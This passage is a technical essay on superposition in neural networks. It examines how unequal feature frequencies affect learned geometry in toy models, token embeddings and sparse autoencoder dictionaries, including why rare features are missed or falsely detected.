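The best arrangement lowers each feature's total interference by about 1 compared with a random arrangement, however many features there are. With two features per dimension, that halves the total. With 100 features per dimension, it reduces the total by only 1%, so training favors an orderly arrangement only weakly.

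Only represented features count here, which explains why the experiment with 400 equal features still produced ordered shapes. The densest shape in that experiment, the square antiprism, holds 8 features in 3 dimensions. Even if every group had taken this shape, the network would have stored 80 features and dropped the other 320. Across the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found, random directions would have had between 4 times (for the tetrahedron) and 1.6 times (for the antiprism) the minimum squared overlap, so order still greatly reduced overlap in those models.

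Irregular tight frames also reach the minimum, so an arrangement may look disordered and still have the lowest possible total overlap.

### Why small shapes stop working

But the ReLU model minimizes a loss that also depends on the signs of the overlaps and on how the total squared overlap is spread among them.

The signs of the overlaps give small shapes an advantage when there are few features per dimension. With two features per dimension, random directions are twice as bad as antipodal pairs by the measure above. The real gap is larger because antipodal pairs have no positive overlaps, while each random direction overlaps positively with about half of the others.

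With more features per dimension, the sizes of the overlaps matter more, and they favor disorder. For example, a network could store 1,000 features in 100 dimensions by dividing the space into 50 perpendicular planes and arranging 20 features in each plane as a regular polygon, or it could give all the features random directions. The total squared overlap per feature is almost the same, 9 for the polygons and 10 for the random directions.

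In the polygons, the total comes entirely from the 19 other features in the same plane, and the nearest neighbors have overlaps of 0.95. For the random directions, it comes from 999 overlaps with a typical size of 0.1. A bias of −0.2 removes most of the false signals caused by small overlaps but only weakens those caused by large ones. When one feature is active at full value, the squared false signals that remain add up to about 2.2 for the polygons and 0.06 for the random directions.

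This only works in a space with many dimensions, because the typical overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/√m. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions but 0.71 in a plane, which is too large for a modest bias to remove.

A real network also has to handle several active features at once, and it can leave some features unrepresented. The next table gives the estimated total loss per input for the same 1,000 features, all equally important. For the random directions, we treat the combined false signal as Gaussian and choose the best common vector length and bias.

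| Arrangement | Density 0.1 | Density 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every feature | 30.8 | 3.3 |
| Store 200 features as antipodal pairs and drop the rest | 25.0 | 2.65 |
| Store all 1,000 in random directions | about 27 | about 1.4 |

At a density of 0.1, about 100 features are active on a typical input. Their false signals add up, so the network does better by storing a few features neatly. At 0.01, only about 10 are active, and the network does better by storing all the features in a disordered arrangement. Both columns have the same number of features and dimensions, so the difference comes entirely from sparsity.

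### What large models with equal features show

Guo and colleagues found a transition of this kind in trained models. They used 10,000 equally important features with the same density, with an average of 50 active at once, and varied the number of dimensions. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, even though nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. One group had vector lengths near zero, and the other was represented with appreciable lengths. The represented group grew with model width until it included every feature.

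If E features are active on average, the width at which this happens grows as

E log(n/E),

multiplied by a constant that depends on the distribution of feature values. The reason is a comparison between two losses. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while the interference from representing it falls as the width grows. For the 1,000 features in our table, the formula gives about 230 dimensions when 100 features are active and 46 when 10 are active. The 100 dimensions in the example fall between the two, so the formula agrees with the table if the constant is near 1.

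This transition concerns how many features a model represents and doesn't directly show how they are arranged. Indirect evidence for disorder comes from Guo and colleagues, who modeled the represented features as vectors of equal length whose combined interference is Gaussian noise, as it would be for random directions. This theory predicted both the number of represented features and the loss of the trained models well.

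However, the theory does not assume a purely random arrangement. Guo and colleagues set the variance of the noise from the smallest possible mean squared overlap, which a random arrangement only approaches. They also warn that the Gaussian approximation discards the fine structure of the vectors and overestimates how much noise gets through the ReLU. In the fully represented models, the predicted loss was slightly higher than the trained loss. They attribute this gap to the models' finite size and report that it disappears in the limit of very large models. At any finite size, the arrangement could keep some regularity that affects the loss too little for this comparison to detect.

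A feature's dimensionality is harder to interpret when there are many features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained models with 10,000 equal features in two dimensions. With enough data, five features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the other 9,995. Yet the five dimensionalities were noticeably below the expected 2/5, which the researchers attributed to the many tiny contributions of the other features.

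If each of the 9,995 nearly dropped features has a vector of length 0.01 pointing in a random direction, together they add 0.5 to the denominator of D_i, which lowers the dimensionality of a pentagon feature from 0.40 to 0.33. A plot of dimensionalities can therefore look smeared even when the main features form a regular pentagon.

### Frequent and rare features in a crowded model

The most detailed measurements on unequal features come from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore. They trained the toy model on 1,000 features whose frequency falls as a power of their rank, p_i ∝ 1/i^α. They varied α from 0, where all features are equally frequent, to 2, where the most frequent feature occurs a million times as often as the rarest. The models had between 10 and 100 dimensions, and each input had one active feature on average. Another set of models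 had 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions.

They also controlled how many features the models kept by adjusting weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights a little at every step. With positive weight decay, the models kept roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones, and dropped the rest. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. To produce strong superposition, they reversed the term so that it pulled every vector towards a length of 1. The models then represented all the features.

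With weak superposition, the loss depends on the total frequency of the features that the model drops, so how quickly it falls with width m depends on the frequency distribution. With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps and is roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. In the larger models, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for densities that fell exponentially, as a power of rank and linearly, respectively. When frequencies were very unequal, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m.

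In the strongly superposed models, the vectors fell into two groups, with lengths slightly above 1 for the more frequent features and slightly below 1 for the rarer ones. The longer group contained about m²/2 features, or all 1,000 when m²/2 exceeded 1,000. The mean squared overlap within this group closely followed the theoretical minimum and so fell as 1/m.

This doesn't show that the frequent features were arranged in an orderly way, because random directions would give almost the same result. For m²/2 vectors in m dimensions, random directions give a value only 22% above the minimum when m is 10 and 5% above it when m is 39.

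The spread of the overlaps is more informative. Liu and colleagues measured the variance of the overlaps' absolute values and compared it with that of random vectors. The variance is zero when every pair of lines meets at the same angle, as in an equiangular tight frame, which can contain at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors in m dimensions. For random directions, the variance is about 0.36/m. Small perpendicular groups would have a higher variance, close to 1/m when there are many features per dimension, because most overlaps are zero and a few are large.

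In most of the trained models, the variance for the frequent features was well below the random value, especially when features had similar frequencies, so these features were arranged more regularly than chance would produce. They spread out over the whole space, and each overlapped a little with all the others. In small shapes such as pentagons and antipodal pairs, by contrast, a feature overlaps strongly with a few others and not at all with the rest.

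The rare features were much more crowded. Their mean squared overlap was above 1/m in every case, and in some models it was close to 1 and barely fell as width increased. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model squeezing its rare features into a small region, where they interfere mostly with one another. This resembles minority collapse in classifiers, where the vectors of rare classes move closer together.

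The reversed weight decay probably contributes to the crowding. It penalizes short vectors, so the network can't easily drop a rare feature that it has no room for. Under ordinary training, some of the crowded features might disappear. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how a network arranges features when it has to keep them all, but weaker evidence about what happens without that constraint.

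Liu and colleagues also call their division into two groups oversimplified. They think the room a feature gets probably decreases gradually with its frequency. When α was large, the variance among the frequent features rose above the random value, which they attribute to the unequal frequencies rather than to a more random arrangement.

### Does inequality itself cause disorder?

Inequality between features rules out the perfect symmetry that keeps regular shapes in place, but it doesn't explain why a network with many features would stop forming small shapes altogether. When there are many features, some of them will have nearly the same frequency. If density is proportional to 1/i, the features ranked 100 and 101 differ by 1%, and all the features ranked from 100 to 250 are within a factor of 2.5. In the small experiment with five features, the pentagon persisted until one feature was about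 2.5 times rarer than the rest. A large model could therefore group features of similar frequency into slightly distorted pentagons.

Inequality can even add a kind of structure. In the theory of Guo and colleagues, random directions treat all represented features alike, so making frequencies more unequal should not change the loss in a very large model that represents everything. In the trained models, the loss fell as frequencies became more unequal. To explain this, Guo and colleagues allowed each feature to have its own leverage score, which acts as the number of dimensions it receives. In a crowded model, the total squared overlap of a feature with all the others is approximately

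1 / (leverage score),

so a feature with twice the room has half the interference. Starting from equal features, they calculated how the best solution changes when frequencies differ slightly. More frequent features receive more room. They then need less filtering, so their biases become less negative and their vectors shorter. The vector lengths in a trained model with 10,000 features changed in the predicted direction.

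Liu and colleagues found the opposite, that the most frequent features have the longest vectors. The reversed weight decay could be responsible, since it acts directly on the lengths. In both studies, frequent features have less interference than rare ones, which a purely random arrangement would not produce.

Correlations between features create other arrangements that aren't polytopes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports features arranged in circles and in clusters of related meaning. The features for the months, for example, are positioned according to how often they are active together.

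Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in a model with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The 20 features overlapped, but those within each set were nearly perpendicular. Researchers looking only for pentagons and tetrahedra might describe both arrangements as disordered. An irregular arrangement is random only if the features' frequencies, importances and correlations can't explain it.

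### How much disorder comes from training?

Some disorder may remain because training stops before it finds the best arrangement. Even a small model with 20 features can arrange them in antipodal pairs in more than 650 million ways. If the features are equal, all of these arrangements have the same loss. If their frequencies differ, the loss is lowest when the most frequent features are paired with the rarest, because paired features are then active together least often.

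The difference can be very small, however. Take four equally important features with densities of 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, stored as two pairs:

| Partners of the most frequent feature and of the others | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.08 with 0.01, and 0.04 with 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 0.08 with 0.02, and 0.04 with 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| 0.08 with 0.04, and 0.02 with 0.01 | 0.0011 |

Choosing the worst pairing instead of the best adds 0.0006 to the loss, while dropping even the rarest feature adds 0.0033, more than five times as much. Training therefore pushes strongly toward forming pairs but only weakly toward forming the best ones. Two features in a plane also can't swap partners without briefly pointing in the same direction, where they interfere heavily. A network is therefore likely to keep whichever pairs it forms first.

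The experiments with two dimensions, where training often stopped in the wrong shape, support this explanation, but it is less clear whether it applies to large models. Henighan and colleagues sometimes had to train several copies of their two-dimensional models and keep the one with the lowest loss, but above three dimensions, the results depended much less on the starting point. With more dimensions, two vectors have more ways to move past each other. Training may therefore get badly stuck less often in large models, while small imperfections become more common because correcting them would hardly lower the loss.

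Elhage and colleagues watched such imperfections disappear in a model with many equal features, which all ended up in antipodal pairs. During training, features jumped between dimensionalities and sometimes swapped places. The loss fell suddenly at each jump, in one case by very little. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. If so, a large model would contain some unfinished shapes no matter when its training stopped.

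A direct test would be to train the same large model many times on unequal features and see whether the runs reach nearly the same loss with different arrangements. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

Too little data can also make the arrangement look disordered. When Henighan and colleagues trained their models on small datasets, the feature vectors were scattered messily. But the hidden vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, because memorizing a few examples was easier than representing 10,000 features. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape.

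This matters more for rare features. In a comment published with the paper, the independent researcher Adam Jermyn reported that models with two dimensions began to represent features properly once each feature had appeared about 10 times in the data. A feature with a density of 0.001 appears that often in about 10,000 examples, and one 100 times rarer in about a million. In a dataset of intermediate size, the frequent features could have a clean arrangement while the rare ones still looked random. This is a prediction, because the features within each of Jermyn's models were all equally frequent.

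### Random directions as a stand-in

Some researchers have used random directions instead of training a toy model when building synthetic data to test methods that recover features from a network's activations. In one set of tests with 256 dimensions, the researchers did this because random points on a sphere in that many dimensions are spread out almost as well as the polytopes that a toy model learns, and because it avoided training another large matrix. They also thought that the toy model's polytopes were unrealistic.

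Random directions become a better substitute as the number of features grows. With 2,560 features in 256 dimensions, their mean squared overlap is only 11% above the minimum. With 512 features, it is twice the minimum, and a trained network could use antipodal pairs instead.

Random directions are a poorer substitute for learned ones when features differ in frequency. Random directions give every feature about the same amount of room, whereas in the models of Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, frequent features had less interference than rare ones. Rare features may therefore be less crowded in a test that uses random directions than in a trained network, so the test could make them look easier to recover than they are.

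## How unequal are the features of trained networks, and what follows?

In a toy model, the experimenter decides how often each feature occurs. In a trained network, researchers have to measure it, and the easiest features to count are *tokens*, the words and word fragments that make up a language model's input and output. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al.) counted tokens in four text collections, using the vocabularies of four families of language models. In every case, a token's frequency fell roughly as a power of its rank, with an exponent close to 1.

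With an exponent of exactly 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the most common token would make up about 9% of the text and the rarest about two in a million. That is a 50,000-fold difference, and a factor of 2.5 was enough to break the pentagon. The curve is uncertain for the rarest tokens, because each count covered only a million tokens and the rarest would appear once or twice.

### Firing rates inside the network

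Hidden layers represent more than tokens. To estimate what they represent, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary, called a *latent*, is a candidate feature. Its firing rate is the share of inputs on which the autoencoder uses it.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that the two most active latents in GPT-2 small, an early language model, fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens. One is more active later in a text and the other earlier. Their training method sets a floor of roughly one token in ten million, so the possible range of firing rates covers more than six orders of magnitude. The logarithm of the firing rate is approximately Gaussian, so most latents are not near either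 extreme.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ranked the latents in some public autoencoders for Google's Gemma models by firing rate. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the rate fell by a factor of 30 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 14 in one of 32,000, following power laws in rank with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57.

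Their second estimate, which they call highly speculative, is based on how quickly language models' loss falls as the models grow. If each improvement comes from learning one more feature, the published rates imply that feature frequency falls with an exponent between 1.07 and 1.34, or by a factor of 140 to 480 over the same ranks. The two estimates differ by about a factor of ten, so neither gives a reliable value for the exponent.

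Estimates of importance are rarer. Gao and colleagues estimated a latent's importance by its average squared activation, and the distribution of the logarithm of this quantity has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Unlike the importance I_i in the toy model, this measure already includes frequency, since a latent that fires twice as often at the same strength scores twice as high. It also approximates how much worse the autoencoder's reconstruction would be without the latent, rather than how much worse the language model would predict text. A direction with small activations could still strongly affect which word the model predicts next.

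### How much of the spread comes from the method

Some of these numbers follow from the autoencoder's settings. The autoencoders of Gao and colleagues keep the k most active of n latents on each token and set the others to zero, so the average firing rate is about k/n, whatever the network contains. For k = 32, it is 0.1% with 32,768 latents and 0.024% with 131,072.

The method also affects both ends of the range. Gao and colleagues suspect that the limit of k latents stops the most active ones from firing more often. The training procedure treats a latent as dead if it does not fire for ten million tokens, and is designed to bring such latents back into use. Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens, so a latent that fires just often enough to avoid being treated as dead would fire once or twice in the sample.

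Latents also may not correspond to the network's features. If a dictionary splits one common feature into ten latents, that feature will look like ten rarer ones. Shi and colleagues describe a more worrying result from Korznikov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, so a good score doesn't establish that the directions correspond to the network's features.

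Features still very likely differ widely in frequency. The token counts don't depend on an autoencoder, and the recovered features include properties that obviously differ in how often they occur. For example, Gao and colleagues found latents for text inside quotation marks and, in GPT-4, for algebraic rings. It would cast doubt on this claim if a method with different assumptions found nearly equal firing rates. The exact distribution is much less certain, and the toy-model results depend on it.

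### Overlaps in the output layer

A language model's output layer scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's vector, just as a classifier scores classes. Researchers know which vector belongs to which token, so they can measure the overlaps between these vectors without an autoencoder.

Liu and colleagues did this for the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. After scaling all vectors to length one, they found that the mean squared overlap roughly follows 1/m, where m is the model's width. They didn't fit a line because the points were too noisy. Before scaling, no token had a vector of length zero, so the models represent every token. The typical length hardly depends on model size.

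For 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the best possible arrangement scores only 1.5% lower than random directions on this measure, so we can't tell from the average whether the arrangement is orderly.

However, the shapes from the toy model have room for only a small fraction of the tokens. Dividing 768 dimensions into perpendicular planes and putting a pentagon in each would fit 1,920 tokens. Even square antiprisms, the densest of those shapes, would hold only 2,048, about 4% of the vocabulary. A model that used only these shapes would have to drop the rest, which these models don't do.

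Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss function may explain why no token disappears. A language model has to give unlikely tokens low scores, and a vector of length zero always gives a score of zero. A rare token can therefore be better represented by a vector that points away from the current context, which gives a negative score. In the toy model, by contrast, a negative bias is enough to keep an absent feature at zero. The toy model's results on dropped features may therefore not apply to a language model's output layer.

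Because the measurement averages over all pairs, it also doesn't show whether rare tokens are more crowded than common ones, as they were in the toy models of Liu and colleagues. They may not be, because in those models the well-separated group could hold about m²/2 features, and the crowding affected the features left over. For a width of 768, m²/2 is almost 295,000, far more than the number of tokens, so every token could belong to the well-separated group.

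Sorting the tokens by frequency and comparing their overlaps would test this prediction. It would be wrong if rare tokens overlapped no more than common tokens that are similarly close in meaning to other tokens. Hidden layers may differ because they could contain far more features than there are tokens.

Language models' prediction losses indirectly support the crowded toy model. Liu and colleagues fitted the part of the loss that depends on width and found that it falls as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91, close to the 1 in their toy model. But wider language models are usually also deeper, and the fit can't separate the two effects. The toy model's explanation would be weaker if models of equal depth but different widths didn't show the same pattern.

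### Looking for regular shapes

Researchers studying hidden layers have to work with the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary. Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine between each latent in Gemma 2 2B and its nearest neighbour. The cosines were substantially higher than random directions would give, though few were close to 1.

In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined one such dictionary and found that all of these neighbours were dead, so the pairs seemed to be left over from training. In the image network Inception-v1, a sizeable fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but the autoencoder may have learned the same feature twice.

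The toy model's shapes rely on negative overlaps, so the nearest neighbour isn't the best place to look for them. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.04, so even a tetrahedron, with cosines of −1/3, should stand out if the autoencoder recovered its corners.

Gao and colleagues did find pairs of latents with cosines close to −1, often among the ten most active latents. In each pair, the less active latent seemed to have no clear meaning. Gao and colleagues think it cancels unwanted activations of the other latent because training failed to find a better solution. In the toy model's antipodal pairs, by contrast, both members are real features.

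They also tested whether the latents divide into perpendicular groups. They found two groups with a blurred boundary between them, rather than hundreds of small polytopes. One group has about a quarter of the latents in a quarter of the dimensions, and the other has the rest. The latents in the smaller group respond to a narrower range of tokens.

But the test could have missed such polytopes. It relies on the singular value decomposition of the latent vectors, which separates directions by their singular values. Identical pentagons in different planes all have the same singular values, so the decomposition can mix the planes. A better test would look directly for small sets of latents that overlap strongly with each other and hardly at all with the rest.

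Nobody appears to have reported the toy model's regular polytopes in a trained language model. Park and colleagues found that language models represent some categories as polytopes, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes these from the toy model's shapes. The features at the corners of Park's polytopes belong to one category, whereas the toy model groups unrelated features to fit them into fewer dimensions. Finding many small groups of unrelated features at the predicted angles in a trained language model would overturn the view that the toy model's shapes occur only in toy models.

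### Related features also form shapes

Even if features in a language model formed a perfect triangle, packing might not be the reason. *Spectral Superposition* distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" could share them because they rarely occur together, so the overlap does little harm. The days of the week could share them because the model uses their order. Removing the overlap would make the first two features easier to read, but it would destroy useful information about the days.

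Researchers have found many arrangements of the second kind. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, and Li and colleagues found that integers lie along a helix. Other studies report that features with related meanings form clusters instead of spreading out as far as possible. The toy model with independent features does not predict these arrangements.

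In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues showed that correlations alone can produce such shapes. In a small test, they trained the ReLU toy model on 12 features whose correlations follow a circle, so that each feature tends to occur with its neighbours. The model arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it had six to ten. The data were the same in both cases, so the shape depended on the number of dimensions.

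They then used real text from Wikipedia. Each input listed which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, appeared in a passage. Related words formed clusters when the model had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, which favors short vectors.

This is because correlated words can help reconstruct each other. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, an overlap between their vectors lets "December" add to the signal for "Christmas" on inputs where "Christmas" is probably present. The model can then rely on shared patterns instead of giving each word a full-length vector. Storing 10,000 words separately requires a total squared length of about 10,000, while projecting them onto the 200 strongest patterns requires 200.

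The clearest example is the months, which the model arranged in a circle. A purely linear readout recovered 98% of the variance of the month features, even though no two of their vectors were perpendicular. The same number of independent, equally common features in that space would cause interference that a linear readout couldn't remove.

Frequency still matters in this model. At 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words well enough to pass Prieto and colleagues' test, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. As they added dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered shape. But the groups differ in both frequency and correlations, so we can't tell from this comparison which caused the difference.

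Researchers could separate these effects by shuffling which passages each word appears in, independently for each word. Every word would keep its frequency, but words would no longer tend to occur together. If frequent words still had more room in the model, frequency would be the likely cause. Any circle or cluster that disappeared would have come from correlations between words.

Some shapes have a third origin, which is the task itself. Networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, arrange the numbers in a circle even when every pair of numbers occurs equally often. Similarly, Prieto and colleagues found that a network trained to give the relative positions of 1,000 US cities arranged the cities as a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. The network needed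 the coordinates for its task, so the map is not a way of saving space.

A regular shape in a trained network is therefore poor evidence that its features are equally common or important. An irregular shape is also poor evidence that their frequencies differ, because correlations or the task could have produced it.

### Why dictionaries miss rare features

Unequal frequencies also affect methods for finding features. Michaud and colleagues give a simple model of an autoencoder in which every feature is either present at full strength or absent, and each needs one latent. A latent for feature i lowers the loss in proportion to the feature's frequency, p_i. With N latents, the best dictionary therefore contains only the N most common features.

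This ignores interference and correlations, but it agrees with what Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model made by Anthropic. According to Michaud and colleagues, that study showed that autoencoders learn features for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur. The cost of finding rarer features then depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank:

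| Exponent of frequency against rank | Source of the exponent | Larger dictionary needed to reach features ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | Gemma dictionary with 32,000 latents | 57 times |
| 0.74 | Gemma dictionary with 16,000 latents | 22 times |
| 1 | Tokens | 10 times |
| 1.34 | Upper estimate from language-model losses | 5.6 times |

If frequency falls slowly, the next tenfold range of frequency has many more features, and the dictionary has to contain most of them before it contains the rarest. Dictionaries may therefore have to be far larger than those in use to include concepts that occur once in a billion tokens, even if the network represents those concepts clearly.

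Common features can make this worse by taking up more than one latent. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on a feature whose values lie on a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe the circle, but adding latents, each active on a shorter arc, could keep lowering the loss slightly. On hollow spheres with more dimensions, adding latents continued to help up to at least 10,000.

Whether this crowds out rare features depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of feature i falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a common curved feature falls as n^−β when that feature has n latents. If β is smaller than α, a growing share of new latents goes to the curved features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

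For example, a hollow sphere might occur on 10% of inputs and have β = 0.05, roughly the value Michaud and colleagues measured for spheres in six to eight dimensions. If the loss with one latent counts as 1 each time the sphere occurs, the thousandth latent on the sphere lowers the average loss by about 3.5 millionths. A latent for a feature that occurs on one input in a million lowers it by at most one millionth, so the autoencoder reduces its loss more by adding the latent to the sphere.

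Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. They suggest that the Gemma slopes imply an α between 0.5 and 0.7, but this doesn't follow from their formula. Frequency falls with exponent 1 + α, so exponents of 0.57 and 0.74 would make α negative, and β could not be smaller than α. They also estimate α from language-model losses and get a value between 0.07 and 0.34, which is above 0.05.

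The shape of the features may matter more. When Michaud and colleagues let a feature vary in strength, so that its values filled a thick shell instead of a hollow sphere, extra latents soon stopped helping. The autoencoder used about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along the axis. If features in language models also vary in strength, which seems realistic, common features won't take up many latents.

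### Why they mix features together

A feature without its own latent can still affect the directions of other latents. Suppose feature B (say, "golden retriever") appears only on inputs that contain feature A ("dog"), and on a tenth of those. Suppose also that both features have strength 1, that their directions are perpendicular, and that the dictionary has a latent for A but none for B.

If the latent fires at strength 1 whenever A is present, the squared error is lowest when the latent's direction is A's direction plus 0.1 times B's, because a tenth of the inputs that contain A also contain B. This reduces the error from missing B by a tenth, but it also adds a little of B to the reconstruction of every dog. If A and B were independent, the latent's direction would not tilt toward B, because the autoencoder's bias could supply B's average value.

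Rarity makes this mixing more likely because rare features are less likely to have latents of their own. Mixing also helps explain why better reconstruction doesn't always mean better features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that stronger correlations let most kinds of autoencoder reconstruct activations more accurately but slightly reduced how well their latents detect individual features.

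### False detections of rare features

Even a latent or readout with exactly the right direction can be unreliable when its feature is rare. Suppose feature A is active on 1% of inputs and feature B on 0.01%, independently of each other and always with strength 1. Their directions overlap, so A puts a false signal of 0.1 on B's readout. If we count B as present whenever the readout is above 0.05, then in a million inputs:

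- B is present on about 100, and the readout detects all of them.
- A is present without B on about 9,999, and the readout detects B on all of these too.

Only about 1% of the apparent detections are correct. Although the overlap is only 0.1, A occurs so much more often than B that its false signals outnumber the real ones. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would see B, but someone who looked at random inputs on which the readout fires would probably conclude that it represents A.

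In this case, raising the threshold to 0.15 removes every false detection at no cost. Real readouts are harder to correct, because the interference comes from many features at once. As an example, suppose 34 features with random directions are active at strength 1 in 768 dimensions. The false signal on another feature's readout then has a typical size of √(34/768), or 0.21. If we treat it as Gaussian, we can place the threshold where false detections are as frequent as the feature itself:

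| How often the feature is active | Threshold | Share of its occurrences detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.78 | 85% |
| 0.0001% | 1.00 | 50% |

Only the feature's frequency differs between rows, while its direction and strength stay the same. At the lowest frequency, half of the feature's occurrences fall below the threshold, yet false detections are still as common as the feature itself. The results will be worse if rare features also have more interference, as the toy models suggest.

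This calculation assumes that the readout points along the feature's own direction. A classifier trained on labelled examples, or *probe*, can do better by using a direction tilted slightly away from those that cause the most interference. But there are few examples of a rare feature to train on. A million inputs contain about 100 examples of a feature active on 0.01% of them, and only about one of a feature 100 times rarer.

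### Tests with known features

Researchers also test autoencoders on synthetic activations, and several of these tests now include unequal frequencies. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a test in which firing rates follow Zipf's law, the power law found in word counts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test is the most detailed one here. They created 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with firing rates from 0.05% to 40% and about 34 features active at once. Some features were correlated, and many could be active only when a more general feature was. They trained several kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are real features.

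They then treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. The best autoencoders scored about 0.88, while probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so the activations contain information that the autoencoders don't separate. The gap is approximate because the latents and the probes may not cover the same features.

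The probes were also 99.98% accurate, but accuracy is nearly meaningless for rare features. A detector that never fires is 99.95% accurate for a feature active on 0.05% of inputs. The probes' F1 score is more informative because it ignores the many inputs on which the detector correctly doesn't fire.

These results support the view that autoencoders miss or mix features even when every feature is a single direction. They provide less evidence about very rare features, because the synthetic firing rates differ by a factor of 800, while those in the dictionaries of Gao and colleagues may differ by a factor of millions. During training on 200 million samples, even the rarest synthetic feature is active about 100,000 times, whereas a latent at the minimum rate of one in ten million would be active about 20 times.

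The feature directions are also nearly random, which may make rare features easier to recover than in a trained network. The benchmark averages its scores over latents, which could hide large differences between common and rare ones. It would be useful to report the scores by frequency range and to repeat the test with directions learned by a toy model.

Other researchers are using the same synthetic features to test the evaluation methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares autoencoders' scores on common benchmarks with how well they recover the known features. The comparison matters because the features of a real language model aren't known, so researchers can calculate only the indirect benchmark scores.

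### Did the network drop the feature, or did the dictionary miss it?

A dictionary may have no latent for a rare concept because the network dropped the corresponding feature, as a toy model would, or because the dictionary is too small to include a feature that the network represents well. A probe can help distinguish these cases. If it can detect the concept in the activations, the information is there and the dictionary has missed it. If a probe trained on enough examples fails, the network may have dropped the feature or stored it in a way that a linear readout can't recover.

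Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the concept has a direction of its own. In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, the word "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the model recovered more than half of its variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames provided evidence for it. A probe trained on ordinary text could use the same evidence. Testing whether the network represents the rare concept itself would require inputs where the concept appears without its usual context, and inputs where that context appears without the concept.
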